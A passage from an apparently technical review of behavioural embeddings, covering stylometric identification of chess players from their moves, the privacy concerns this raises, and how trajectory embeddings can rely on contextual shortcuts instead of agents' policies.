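Transfer between conditions also cannot replace a second session. It shows that the embedding describes more than one version of the task, but if a person does both versions on the same day, fatigue or low motivation can affect both. A participant who is careless that day would make more random choices in both versions, and the embedding would correctly predict this without describing anything permanent.

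The rat experiments come closer to the necessary test. Miller and colleagues fitted each network to a rat's odd-numbered or even-numbered sessions and tested its predictions on the other sessions, so whatever the network learned had to hold beyond a single session. But they did not use one rat's network to predict another rat's behaviour, so the results do not show how much of the prediction depends on the individual and how much applies to rats in general.

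## Recognising chess players from their moves

Online chess sites hold thousands of games by a single person, often over several years, whereas the choice experiments recorded each person only briefly. Every game carries a username, so researchers can test whether an embedding distinguishes individuals. They take some games by an unnamed player and try to find the same player in a list of candidates. This is called behavioural stylometry, after the older practice of identifying authors by their writing style.

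### From moves to a player vector

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, built an encoder that works in three stages:

1. Each move enters as two pictures of the board, one from before the move and one from after it. A convolutional network turns the pair into 320 numbers.
2. A transformer reads the player's moves in one game, in order, and combines them into a game vector of 512 numbers.
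3. The player's vector is the average of the game vectors.

The system has no decoder or information bottleneck, and it cannot play chess. A version that used 128 numbers for its representations stopped improving while the version with 512 was still learning. Only the loss encourages the encoder to discard information, by rewarding it for capturing what a player's games have in common.

That loss comes from speaker verification, the task of confirming who is talking in a recording. Each training batch contains 20 games by each of 40 players. For a game with vector y by player j, the encoder computes a similarity to the average vector cₖ of every player k in the batch:

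Sₖ = w cos(y, cₖ) + b

L = −Sⱼ + log Σₖ exp(Sₖ)

Training also adjusts w and b. As with the contrastive loss for poker players, L is small when the game is much closer to its own player than to the others. If all 40 similarities are equal, L is log 40, or 3.7 nats.

When McIlroy-Young and colleagues compare a game's vector y with the average for its player j, they leave y out of that average to avoid trivial solutions. Suppose the encoder gave all the games vectors at right angles to one another. An average of 20 games that included y would still have a cosine of 1/√20, or 0.22, with y, while every other player's average would have a cosine of zero. Training could then raise w to reduce the loss, to 1.6 nats at w = 10 and below 0.001 at w = 50, even though the encoder had learned nothing about the players. With y left out, its cosine with player j's average is also zero, and the loss stays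 at 3.7 nats whatever the value of w.

### Finding one player among thousands

McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained the encoder on 63.7 million blitz games by 16,181 amateurs on Lichess, a chess site. In blitz, each player has only a few minutes. In the main test, the system had to identify 578 players whose games it had not trained on, from a list of 2,844 candidates. It averaged the vectors of 100 games by the unnamed player, did the same for 100 different games by each candidate, and chose the candidate with the closest average. To keep memorised openings out of the test, the researchers used only the moves from move 15 onwards.

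The system identified the right player 86.0 per cent of the time, compared with 0.04 per cent for random guessing. It did no better on players it had trained on (85.3 per cent), so the encoder had learned differences that also apply to new players. This required training on many players. An encoder trained on only 400 identified 49.7 per cent of the same 578 players.

Accuracy fell to 54 per cent when the researchers tried to identify all 41,184 players with at least 1,000 games from among the whole group. It was lower still for 408 leading players from two websites, of whom the system identified 30.8 per cent among 2,157 candidates of similar standing. Adding thousands of amateurs to the list hardly changed this (30.1 per cent), so the encoder rarely confuses a top player with an amateur but often confuses top players with one another. Top players may be inherently harder to tell apart,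 since they more often find the same best move. Training the encoder only on amateurs may also have lowered its accuracy. An encoder trained on top players did even worse (10.6 per cent), but it was trained on far fewer games.

Chess sites rate players by their results, and players with very different ratings make very different mistakes, so the system could have been recognising skill. McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore repeated the test within bands of 100 rating points. The system identified 97.6 per cent of 297 players rated in the 1600s and 92.5 per cent of 522 players rated in the 1900s. Both groups were smaller than the one in the main test, which makes the task easier, but an encoder that measured only skill would have done little better than chance.

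### How much the openings reveal

Most players study a few openings and repeat them, so the first moves of a game can reveal who is playing. To measure this, McIlroy-Young and colleagues built a baseline without learning. It records the player's first five moves in the available part of each game and averages these records over 100 games.

| Players to identify | Candidates | Encoder, whole games | Baseline, whole games | Encoder, from move 15 | Baseline, from move 15 |
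|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 578 new amateurs | 2,844 | 97.9% | 92.9% | 86.0% | 24.4% |
| 408 new top players | 2,157 | 55.4% | 65.1% | 30.8% | 3.9% |

With whole games, the baseline scores within five points of the encoder for amateurs and beats it by almost ten for top players. A high score on whole games is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned how someone makes decisions. With only the moves from 15 onward, the baseline can't rely on earlier moves, and the encoder is far ahead.

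However, starting at move 15 removes the openings from the test but not from training, where the encoder was trained on stretches of up to 32 moves from any part of the game. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained a second encoder only on stretches that began at move 15 or later. Given the same test moves, it identified 39.0 per cent of 232 players, while the main encoder identified 99.3 per cent. Those moves therefore contain enough information to identify nearly every player, but the second encoder had not learned to find it. The researchers think the main encoder draws on what it learned about openings. This is plausible because the position at move 15, especially the pawn structure, often still shows which opening was played.

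In a t-SNE plot of top players' embeddings, computed only from move 15 onwards, players with the same favourite first move are close together. The researchers also split individual players' games as White by whether they opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. A player's average embeddings for the two groups were typically 0.27 apart in cosine distance, about as far apart as the averages of two different players.

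The system can identify players because both sets of 100 games are random samples from the same player's record, so they contain roughly the same mixture of openings and have similar averages. If a player switched to new openings, the match could fail.

### Memorised context or part of a player's style

McIlroy-Young and colleagues treat openings mainly as a nuisance because they are "memorized patterns of play rather than new decisions being made". On this view, an encoder that relies on openings has learned which positions a player's games tend to reach, not how the player thinks. Kang and Narasimhan similarly describe Lichess games as a setting where repeated openings tie a player's identity to context.

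But a player also chooses the opening. The first move is an action in a particular state, so a lasting preference for it is as much a part of the player's policy, π(a | s), as any later habit. The choice may also reflect a wider taste, as when someone who enjoys attacking picks openings that lead to open positions. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 50 people, most of them connected with a university tournament. When asked what makes a player recognisable, 60 per cent chose preferred openings and 88 per cent chose a tendency to attack or defend.

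Both views are reasonable, and which one matters depends on how the embedding is used. Someone trying to identify an anonymous account can use the openings without caring what they mean. A coach or training partner needs to know what the player will do in unfamiliar positions, and a list of favourite openings doesn't help much with that. Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions and so makes memorised openings useless, could be used to separate the two. If an encoder could match a person's Chess960 games to their ordinary games, it would have to be using something other than the opening repertoire.

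### One model for each player

Before the encoder, the same group developed a more laborious method, described in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022; preprint 2020). They started with Maia, a network that predicts the moves of typical human players, and trained a separate copy on the games of each of 400 people who had played at least 20,000 games. To identify an unnamed player, they ran all 400 models on that player's games and chose the model that predicted the most moves correctly.

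A model is only about four or five percentage points more accurate on its own player than on others, but this difference adds up over many moves. Suppose the right model predicts 55 per cent of moves, each wrong model predicts 50 per cent, and their errors are independent. Over 3,000 moves, the right model predicts 150 more moves correctly than a given wrong one, on average, with a standard deviation of about 39. The chance that at least one of the 399 wrong models does better is then about 2 per cent.

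The next table shows how often the method found the right player among the 400.

| Number of games | All moves | After 5 moves by each side | After 15 moves by each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

With ten games, removing each side's first five moves nearly halves the accuracy. Having fewer moves to judge by probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because a hundred games from the later starting point almost certainly contain more moves than 30 games from the earlier one, yet they give much lower accuracy.

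Using 100 games from move 15 onwards, the separate models identified 55.2 per cent of the same 400 players and the encoder identified 95.3 per cent. The opening baseline, using moves 16 to 20, reached 47.8 per cent, so the separate models were only slightly better than a record of five moves. With whole games, the separate models and the encoder were almost equal, at 98.3 and 99.5 per cent. The encoder had the advantage of learning from thousands of other players, but a version trained on just these 400 still identified 82.5 per cent from move 15.

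In the poker experiments, too, models trained to identify players recognised them better than models trained to imitate them. Part of the difference in chess may come from scoring the separate models by their number of correct predictions. This count ignores how much probability a model gave to each move, so a model that ranks the player's move second gets no credit for it.

When the researchers used only blunders, which they defined as moves that lowered the player's chance of winning by more than 10 per cent, the separate models identified 98.9 per cent of players. People's mistakes therefore seem to be at least as distinctive as their good moves, although a player can also repeat the same mistake in a familiar opening. The researchers also tested the models on games from December 2020, which were later than any in the training data, and found essentially the same results. The study of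 patients with depression and bipolar disorder lacked this kind of test, which rules out the possibility that the models recognised only a single session. However, a gap of up to a month is too short to show that a style lasts for years.

### Style vectors that can play

Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, combine a compact embedding of each player with the ability to predict moves. All players share one network and a set of small adjustments to its weights. Each player has a style vector of 256 numbers that determines how the adjustments are mixed. To add a new player, the researchers freeze everything else and fit a vector to 100 games. To identify who played a set of unnamed games, they fit a new vector to those games and find the known player whose vector is closest.

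This identified 94.4 per cent of players from a list of 47,864, all of whom were in the training population. It identified 87.6 per cent of 10,000 new players from a list of the same size. Both tests used whole games, so their results can be compared with the encoder's 97.9 per cent but not its 86.0 per cent. Omi and colleagues acknowledge that openings may have an outsized effect on identification and suggest fitting separate vectors to the opening, middlegame and endgame.

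The players' vectors reflect skill and style as well as identity. A vector fitted to the pooled games of two players lies close to the average of their individual vectors. Moving gradually from a weaker player's vector to a stronger player's raises the share of games won fairly steadily. The researchers also made simulated players use their two bishops more effectively by adding to their vectors the average difference between the vectors of players who did this well and those of everyone else.

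In Rocket League, a video game in which players use cars to play football, the same method identified 86.7 per cent of 1,000 players from a pool of 2,000. The game has no long memorised openings like those in chess, which suggests that players can be recognised without them. However, all of these players had been in the training population, and some of the signal may come from their equipment, such as whether they steer with a keyboard or a controller.

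### Grandmasters

Top players remain difficult to recognise from their moves. Frisoni and colleagues trained a separate small language model on the games of each of ten grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. On average, a model predicted its own player's moves correctly 48.3 per cent of the time, and the other nine models were correct 46.6 per cent of the time on the same games. This 1.7-point lead is well below the four or five points found for amateurs, though the two studies used different models. For Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, the player with the fewest games, the other models were slightly more accurate than his own.

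Each model also gave higher probability to its own player's moves than to those of the other grandmasters. The advantage was largest in the opening but continued through the middlegame and endgame. Opening choice could still explain some of the later advantage, because a player who always chooses the same openings will also reach similar middlegames, and the model will have trained on more of them. Frisoni and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the later advantage rules out memorised openings as the explanation. In their discussion of limitations, they accept that some of the signal may come from opening repertoires, repeated structures or the opponents a player happened to face.

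Frisoni and colleagues also trained an encoder to identify the ten grandmasters from pictures of the board. The right player was among its five closest matches 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing, and among its three closest 68 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent. The encoder had learned something, but much less than the amateur results might suggest. It had only 1,000 training games per player. They do not report how often its first choice was correct.

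A different measure seems to separate top players perfectly. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, compared 16 leading players of the twentieth century. They compressed the boards before and after each move into a point on a two-dimensional map and measured how much the distributions of points differed. The divergence was at most 0.069 between two sets of games by the same player and at least 0.101 between games by different players.

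But this measure depends on which positions occur as well as what the player does in them. Players from similar periods had similar distributions, and Sogliuzzo and colleagues note that some of the differences may reflect changes in chess theory and opening preparation. They also used the measure to judge artificial imitations of the players. Adding a search through possible continuations reduced the divergence from 0.141 to 0.101, although the share of correctly predicted moves fell from 45.5 to 26.3 per cent. They take this as a sign that predicting moves is a poor test of style. It could equally mean that the measure is too coarse, especially since the imitations were given positions from the real player's games before choosing each move.

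Style can also be defined without reference to openings. In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Turk and Polson (2026) describe a game by how difficult each position is, how accurate the player's move is and how often the player's moves match a chess program's first choice. Two players with different openings could therefore have the same style. Turk and Polson then test whether new games fit the player's usual pattern, mainly to detect cheating. Someone who secretly consults a program may become more accurate just after the position becomes difficult, even if their average accuracy looks normal. So far, the evidence that the method works comes from simulated players.

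### Privacy

Many chess players keep a second account under another name, for example to try ideas before a tournament. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that their encoder could link such accounts, and that anonymity often matters most to people with little power. The same approach could apply to more sensitive data, such as records of driving or mobile phone movements. The vectors might also reveal a person's gender or nationality, but the researchers did not test this because their data lack this information.

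The published accuracy probably overstates how easily someone could identify the player behind a real anonymous account. In the main test, the known and unnamed games came from the same account and had the same mixture of openings. A person's second account may differ in both openings and speed of play. The test also guaranteed that the right player was on the list. If the player might be missing, the system needs a threshold for rejecting poor matches. If it still wrongly matched one pair of unrelated players in 10,000, a search through 41,184 accounts would produce about four false matches, any of which could lead to a false accusation.

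Players can partly protect their anonymity by changing their openings, which moves a player's vector about as far as the distance to another player. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that this places the burden on the people who want to stay anonymous. Changing openings may also stop working if encoders learn to rely less on them.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also raise the concern that someone could practise against a model of a future opponent, or use a humanlike model to get past cheat-detection software. Imitating a player also now takes less data. Their models of individual players improved on Maia only for people with several thousand games, but *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes a method that starts from similar known players and can adapt to a new one with as few as 20 games.

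Some researchers have responded by restricting access to their models. The researchers who built the 2021 encoder said they might keep the model and full training code private because of ethical concerns, and Frisoni and colleagues withheld the weights of their identification model. This hinders research, since Frisoni and colleagues could not obtain the earlier encoder to compare it with theirs. Restricting access may also offer limited protection, because the games are public and the papers describe the methods in enough detail for a capable group to build something similar.

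## Testing whether embeddings capture policies or shortcuts

A chess player's favourite openings can identify them without showing how they would play in an unfamiliar position. The same problem can arise whenever researchers record different agents in different circumstances. An embedding that stores only those circumstances can pass tests in which they stay the same, but fail when the agents are placed in new ones.

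### Two robots in two rooms

Suppose two cleaning robots, A and B, work in the same building, and in every recorded episode A was in the east room and B was in the west room. A passes obstacles on the left 80 per cent of the time, and B does so 20 per cent of the time. One embedding stores only the room. Another stores only the side that the robot chose more often at five obstacles. A researcher fits a probe to each embedding and tests it on new episodes.

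| Test episodes | Accuracy from the room | Accuracy from the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot in its usual room | 100% | 94% |
| Both robots in the east room | 50% | 94% |
| Robots in each other's rooms | 0% | 94% |

The 94 per cent is the chance that a robot chooses its usual side at least three times out of five. In the usual rooms, the embedding that ignores the habit scores higher, so it would look better in an ordinary test. The probe also has to stay fixed when the robots exchange rooms. If the researcher refits it afterwards, it will learn that "east" now means B and score 100 per cent again.

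The probability of a trajectory shows which part of it belongs to the agent. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, write it as

P(τ) = p(s₀) ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The environment determines the starting state s₀ and the transition probabilities P, and only π is the agent's policy. But an encoder can also pick up p(s), the share of time the agent spends in each state, and p(a), how often it takes each action. The overall action frequencies depend on both the policy and the states:

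p(a) = Σₛ p(s) π(a | s)

Suppose one robot turns left at red signs and right at blue ones, and another does the reverse. On a route where 80 per cent of the signs are red, the first turns left 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. If half the signs are red, both turn left half the time, so an embedding based only on action frequencies would not distinguish their opposite policies. Such an embedding could also make one policy look like two, because the first robot would turn left only 20 per cent of the time on a route where 80 per cent of the signs are blue.

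*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a general definition of a shortcut by dividing a predictor's input into a core feature and a spurious feature. The spurious feature carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks during training, but carries none during later use. In the cleaning robot example, the habit is the core feature and the room is the spurious one. The predictor can use the room to correct the 6 per cent of cases in which the habit is misleading, but this stops working when both robots work in the same room.

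This definition can exclude shortcuts that a network uses. After several hundred obstacles, the habit alone identifies the robot almost perfectly, so the room adds practically nothing even in training and hardly counts as spurious under the definition. A network may still rely on the room because it is easier to learn than the habit. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a small network. The correct rule is "exclusive or", which requires combining two inputs, and the shortcut is a simpler, linear feature. When the shortcut's correlation with the answer is as strong as possible, the shortcut eventually dominates what the network learns.

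### When visited states are part of the behaviour

Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020), in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, argue that comparing actions in a fixed set of states can be misleading, and describe agents by the states they visit instead. Two policies may differ only at a doorway, where one agent goes through and the other turns back. Their actions are almost identical, but only one agent explores the second room. Two policies may also differ only in states that neither can reach, so a comparison of their actions shows a difference even though the agents behave the same way.

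One method fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the combined set of states that the policies visit. For each policy, it then moves the centres towards the states that policy visits, and uses the list of new centres to represent the policy.

Kanervisto and colleagues note that the method requires the same environment for every policy. If the starting conditions are also the same, lasting differences in p(s) must come from the policies. If the cleaning robots chose their own rooms, the room would be a real part of their behaviour. It would be a shortcut if a person had assigned the rooms, or if we wanted to predict what the robots would do after someone moved them. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) similarly distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that data sampling introduces, and points out that both can lead to shortcuts.

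Zhu and colleagues examine when unlabelled trajectories contain enough information to recover policies. In their model, each trajectory comes from one of K reward functions and one of H temperatures, which control how randomly the agent acts. For a known environment and some restrictions on the rewards, they prove that the distribution of trajectories determines all the groups if two conditions hold. Every state must be reachable from every other, and each trajectory must have at least 2KH|S| − 1 steps, where |S| is the number of states. With two rewards, two temperatures and a grid of 80 squares, 639 steps are enough, though fewer may also work. A locked door between the two rooms would break the first condition, because recordings from the east room couldn't show what the robot would do in the west room.

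Even a parameter meant to describe the agent may reflect its circumstances. Zhu and colleagues applied their model to 140 yearly migration records from 79 white storks and found four groups of rewards and three temperatures. Storks with higher temperatures tended to be further ahead along the route. They suggest that the leading birds search for rising air while the followers use the leaders' movements as cues. If so, a stork's temperature partly describes its current place in the flock, which may change.

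### Fitting a vector to each episode

Kang and Narasimhan designed their method, Behavioral INR, to recover π(a | s) without any labels for the agents. An implicit neural representation, or INR, is a network that stores an image as a function from each pixel's coordinates to its colour. Behavioral INR uses a function from states to actions, and assumes that a single policy acts throughout each episode. It works as follows:

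1. Each training episode has its own vector z of 64 numbers.
2. A network f, shared by all episodes, takes a state and predicts an action. The vector changes the network's behaviour by scaling and shifting the signals in its hidden layers.
3. Training adjusts the network and all the vectors together to reduce the error in the predicted actions.
4. For a new episode, the researchers freeze the network and fit only a new vector, in 40 optimisation steps.

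For continuous actions, the last step looks for the vector that minimises, in simplified notation,

Σₜ ‖aₜ − f(sₜ, z)‖² + λ‖z‖²

where λ is 0.0001. Omi and colleagues fitted vectors to chess players in a similar way, but with 100 games per player and names for the players in training.

An encoder can summarise anything in the trajectory, including where the agent was, whereas a fitted vector can reduce the error only by changing the predicted actions. The network already receives the state, so the vector doesn't have to encode which room the agent is in.

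The vector still depends on which states the episode contains. If a robot meets only red signs, every vector that predicts its turns at red signs fits equally well, whatever it implies about blue ones. Two episodes by the same robot can therefore produce different vectors if they come from different places. The shared network can compensate only if it has learned from other agents how behaviour at red signs relates to behaviour at blue ones. The network may also ignore the vector. If robot A is always in the east room and robot B is always in the west, the network can learn a separate behaviour for each room, and the vector need not contain any information about the robots.

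### Splits that hold the policy fixed

Kang and Narasimhan test whether an embedding relies on shortcuts by keeping the policies the same and changing the states or actions in the test data. They divide each dataset into a usual region and a shifted one, then combine the two regions in several ways.

| Split | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Both policies in the usual region | Both in the usual region |
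| Single shift | Both in the usual region | One in each region |
| Conflation | One in each region | The same regions as in training |
| Specialisation | Both in the usual region | Both in the shifted region |
| Generalisation | Both in the shifted region | Both in the usual region |

Two further splits add a policy absent from training. Conflation resembles the original recordings of the cleaning robots, because each policy stays in its own region in both training and testing. A shortcut should work well under conflation and poorly under specialisation or generalisation.

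The meaning of "shifted" depends on the data. For Formula 1 drivers, the researchers held out the Monaco Grand Prix. For DROID, a dataset of people operating robot arms, they held out one family of tasks. For Lichess, they held out regions of similar board positions that different players reach, so that openings would be less useful. For a simulated four-legged robot, they selected moments at which different policies take similar actions. This makes p(a) less informative, but the policies may still be in different states at those moments, so p(s) needs a separate check.

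### Hopper and random functions

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and its policies were saved at different stages of learning. In the public recordings, policies from early and late in learning tend to visit different states, and all four main methods identified the policies perfectly even under specialisation. Kang and Narasimhan therefore generated larger datasets with longer episodes and harder test splits. The next table gives the results for the largest dataset, again under specialisation, as means and standard deviations over two training runs.

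| Method | Probe accuracy | Median squared error in actions |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral INR | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.398 ± 0.123 |
| Variational encoder | 0.76 ± 0.22 | 0.313 ± 0.013 |
| Encoder with an INR decoder | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.387 ± 0.044 |
| Encoder with a diffusion decoder | 0.50 ± 0.00 | 0.995 ± 0.030 |

The third method is the most useful comparison because it uses the same type of decoder as Behavioral INR but produces the vector with an encoder. The comparison suggests that Behavioral INR's advantage comes from fitting the vector. Part of the advantage may also come from using more data, since the encoders use 16-step histories, while a vector can be fitted to a whole episode.

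With only two runs, the averages are uncertain. A mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.22 imply that the variational encoder scored about 0.92 in one run and 0.61 in the other. The encoder also predicted actions better than Behavioral INR. Kang and Narasimhan explain that a model can predict the next action from local patterns or shortcuts without separating the policies.

The advantage almost disappears when the shift is reversed. Under generalisation on the same Hopper data, Behavioral INR had a probe accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.72 for the variational encoder. A nearest-neighbour test identified 99 to 100 per cent of the policies with all four methods, so their embeddings evidently all contained enough information to identify the policies, but in a form that a linear probe could not fully use.

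Kang and Narasimhan also created artificial policies from random smooth functions. On these, Behavioral INR had a probe accuracy of 0.61 (standard deviation 0.11), the same as a model that describes each episode by four codes chosen from a list of 256 (standard deviation 0.05). The model with discrete codes did better in the nearest-neighbour test, at 0.59 compared with 0.48. The probe results are for the specialisation split according to the paper's text, but for the generalisation split according to the table's caption. The caption is probably right, because a second table repeats most of the numbers under generalisation.

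### Drivers, robot operators and chess players

The results on records of people are mixed. The paper's main comparison gives these probe accuracies for the specialisation split, without standard deviations:

| Data | Behavioral INR | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Formula 1 drivers | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| DROID operators | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Lichess players | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With 21 drivers, random guessing would be right about 5 per cent of the time. Both methods do better than that, but neither recognises drivers reliably. Under generalisation, all the methods Kang and Narasimhan compared scored between 0.04 and 0.05, no better than chance. The method's lead on Formula 1 data therefore doesn't show that it can recognise drivers after any change of circuit.

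The tables are also inconsistent. One lists the Formula 1 score of 0.19 under the split without a shift, but the fullest table gives 0.27 for that split and 0.19 for specialisation. For DROID under specialisation, the fullest table gives Behavioral INR 0.67, level with the best of the other methods it includes. For Lichess, its scores are lower than the other table's, at 0.35 for Behavioral INR and 0.49 for the variational encoder. Behavioral INR therefore scores below the variational encoder on Lichess in both tables, but its rank on DROID depends on which table is correct.

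The fullest table includes both conflation and generalisation, so it allows a more direct check for shortcuts. On DROID, the variational encoder's accuracy fell from 0.91 under conflation to 0.60 under generalisation, and Behavioral INR's fell from 0.59 to 0.44. On Lichess, the encoder's fell from 0.75 to 0.51, while Behavioral INR's rose from 0.26 to 0.33. We would expect this pattern if the encoder benefits more from shortcuts, although the splits may also differ in difficulty for other reasons. But the encoder still identified more people than Behavioral INR under generalisation, so it had apparently also learned more about how they act.

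Kang and Narasimhan attribute the encoders' success on Lichess partly to repeated openings and other shortcuts. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their test, which held out shared positions to make openings less useful. Either the split did not remove the shortcut, or the encoder recognised something else. A simple histogram of states and actions scored 0.49, well below the encoder's 0.70, so the encoder probably used more than rough frequencies.

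The Formula 1 vectors also reflect the circuit, and in the researchers' plots, track identity was easier to extract than driver identity. They explain that a driver's policy also depends on the track. But if the state includes the car's position on the track, a single policy π(a | s) can cover every circuit, and the driver's vector would ideally stay the same across circuits. A vector fitted to one race, however, can describe only the part of the policy that the race reveals.

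### Embeddings built from skills

Ge, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Informative Trajectory Embeddings for Imitation, Classification and Regression*, also learn trajectory embeddings without agent or reward labels. Their method first divides a trajectory into skills, which are patterns of action lasting several steps. This stage penalises the description length of the skills, so a trajectory that needs many skill changes or rare skills has a higher penalty. A transformer then processes the sequence of skill and boundary probabilities, and a variational encoder compresses the result into an embedding. A decoder predicts each action from the state and the embedding.

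Ge and colleagues prove that training the decoder to reconstruct the whole trajectory is the same as training it to imitate the actions. Taking the logarithm of the trajectory's probability gives

log p(τ | z) = log p(s₀) + Σ log π̂(aₜ | sₜ, z) + Σ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The decoder affects only the middle term, so it gains nothing by reproducing where the agent went. But the encoder still sees the states, so it can use the agent's location as a clue to the agent's policy.

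Ge and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots. For each robot, they recorded 300 trajectories from each of three versions of one learner, with low, medium and expert ability. A classifier identified the ability level from the embedding with 100 per cent accuracy. The classifier was equally accurate when they replaced the skill extractor with a simple network, so this result is not evidence that skills help. The result also does not rule out shortcuts, because the low-ability Hopper earned an average of 409 points and the expert 3,207, and such different performers are likely to visit different states. They did not test the embeddings with states or actions shifted.

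A rival encoder without rewards classified the Hopper trajectories at chance level (34 per cent accuracy), yet a network could predict their rewards from its embeddings with an error of only 3.8 per cent. The three ability levels have very different rewards, so a prediction this accurate is enough to identify the level. The low classification accuracy therefore probably reflects a problem with the classifier, not missing information in the embeddings.

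The imitation results provide better evidence for the method. Ge and colleagues trained a policy that received a trajectory's embedding and had to match that trajectory's reward. For Hopper, the average error was 0.9 per cent with skills and 24.6 per cent without them. When they changed one number in the embedding at a time, one made a simulated walker lean forward or fall backward, and another made it stroll or sprint. The embeddings can therefore control how an agent acts, which a record of its location could hardly do. They illustrate this for only two dimensions in each of two environments.

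### Why a bottleneck can keep a shortcut

An information bottleneck removes unnecessary detail from the embedding, but not necessarily shortcuts, because it penalises the amount of information regardless of its source. If a shortcut helps the decoder to predict, training can favour keeping it.

Suppose a decoder predicts on which side a cleaning robot will pass the next obstacle, without receiving the room as input. If the embedding stores the room, which identifies the robot, the average loss is 0.500 nats. If the embedding stores the side the robot chose more often at five earlier obstacles, the loss is 0.545, because those choices are sometimes misleading. With no embedding, the loss is 0.693. Both embeddings hold one bit (0.693 nats) and so incur the same penalty, which means that storing the room is always better. Raising the bottleneck weight β does not help, because storing the more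 frequent side stops being worthwhile at β = 0.21, while storing the room remains worthwhile up to 0.28.

If the decoder can see the room, it does not need the embedding in the original data, because it can predict the habit from the room alone. The bottleneck will then remove all information about the robot from the embedding, and the decoder itself will rely on the shortcut.

Experiments with images also suggest that a compact representation can be a sign of shortcut learning. *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (2022) measured how much information a network kept about its input during training. The amount rose at first, then fell sharply once the network had learned the shortcut. The more reliable the shortcut, the less information the network kept in the end.

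Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) prove in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* that even a perfect bottleneck, the smallest representation that keeps everything relevant to the answer, can contain spurious features when it is learned from skewed data. This can happen even if the skew doesn't change the correct answer to any input. If the training data include every input that can occur, however, the smallest representation is also correct for data without the skew. Rare combinations of agent and context are therefore valuable training data.

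More data can help for a similar reason. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare models by the bits needed to describe both the model and the data:

total = L(model) + N × (average bits per example)

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe, and the correct rule takes 1,000 but saves 0.1 bits on every example. The correct rule gives a shorter total description once the number of examples, N, exceeds 9,000. In the original recordings of the cleaning robots, predicting from the room never gives a wrong answer, so the correct rule saves nothing and more recordings of the same kind will not help.

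This theory concerns the complexity of the whole model. A bottleneck limits the information in each embedding instead, but the trade-off is similar. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with misleading colours and watermarks, and found that neural networks changed which features they used roughly as it predicts. They also point out that more data can have the opposite effect, because a complicated environmental cue, such as a long list of watermarks, may become worth learning only when the dataset is large.

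### Removing information about the environment

A more targeted penalty removes information about the environment alone. Sang, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *PAnDR*, learn one embedding for the policy, z_π, and another for the environment, z_e, then reduce the mutual information between them. They use the estimate

I(z_e; z_π) ≤ E[log q(z_e | z_π)] − E′[log q(z_e | z_π)]

where q is a network that tries to predict the environment's embedding from the policy's. E averages over pairs from the same recordings and E′ over independent pairs. Because this is an upper bound, at least when q is accurate, it suits a penalty better than the lower bound that Jin and colleagues used in their bottleneck. A second term in the loss discourages the two embeddings from losing information that they need to keep between them.

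Removing either term lowered the rewards that the system's policies earned in new environments. This shows that both terms helped the system adapt, but Sang and colleagues did not measure how well the embeddings identified policies.

Their data were also unusually favourable, because they ran every training policy in every training environment. For a simulated ant walking in wind, they ran 15 policies in 15 wind directions, with 50 episodes of each combination, or 11,250 episodes in total. Knowing the environment then doesn't help identify the policy, so the penalty can remove information about the environment without harming the policy embedding.

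In the original recordings, each cleaning robot has its own room, so the same penalty would remove all information about the robot's identity along with the information about the room. The penalty cannot determine which of two perfectly correlated properties belongs to the agent.

A policy may also have real features that come from its environment. *Fast Adaptation via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions* (2020), on which PAnDR builds, describes ants that learned to push with a force suited to the wind they trained in. That force is part of how they act, even when the wind changes. A penalty on everything related to the training environment would remove this information from the embedding. The researchers coloured plots of their embeddings by policy and by environment, and found the two kinds of information mostly separate, except that the environment embedding for the ants also contained information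 about the policy.

### Matching the contexts

The most dependable remedy is to record each agent in the same range of contexts. If both cleaning robots work in both rooms, the room no longer identifies them, and an encoder has to use their habits to tell them apart. When the agents have labels, contrastive training can strengthen this by pairing episodes of one agent from different rooms and comparing them with episodes of the other agent from the same room. Wang and colleagues similarly paired poker trajectories played against different opponents.

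Researchers often cannot assign people to contexts, but they can give more weight to rare combinations of person and context. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a model to reduce the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. If A occasionally works in the west room, those episodes can form their own group. Zhou and colleagues show that this can fail when a group mixes helpful and misleading examples, because both then get more weight. Their version also adjusts the weight of individual examples within each group, and it did better on one image task and two language tasks. Forming such groups requires knowing which agent produced each episode, and Behavioral INR works without that information.

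Matching has a drawback when choosing the context is part of the behaviour. For example, comparing chess players only in positions that many of them reach would also discard their real preferences for certain openings.

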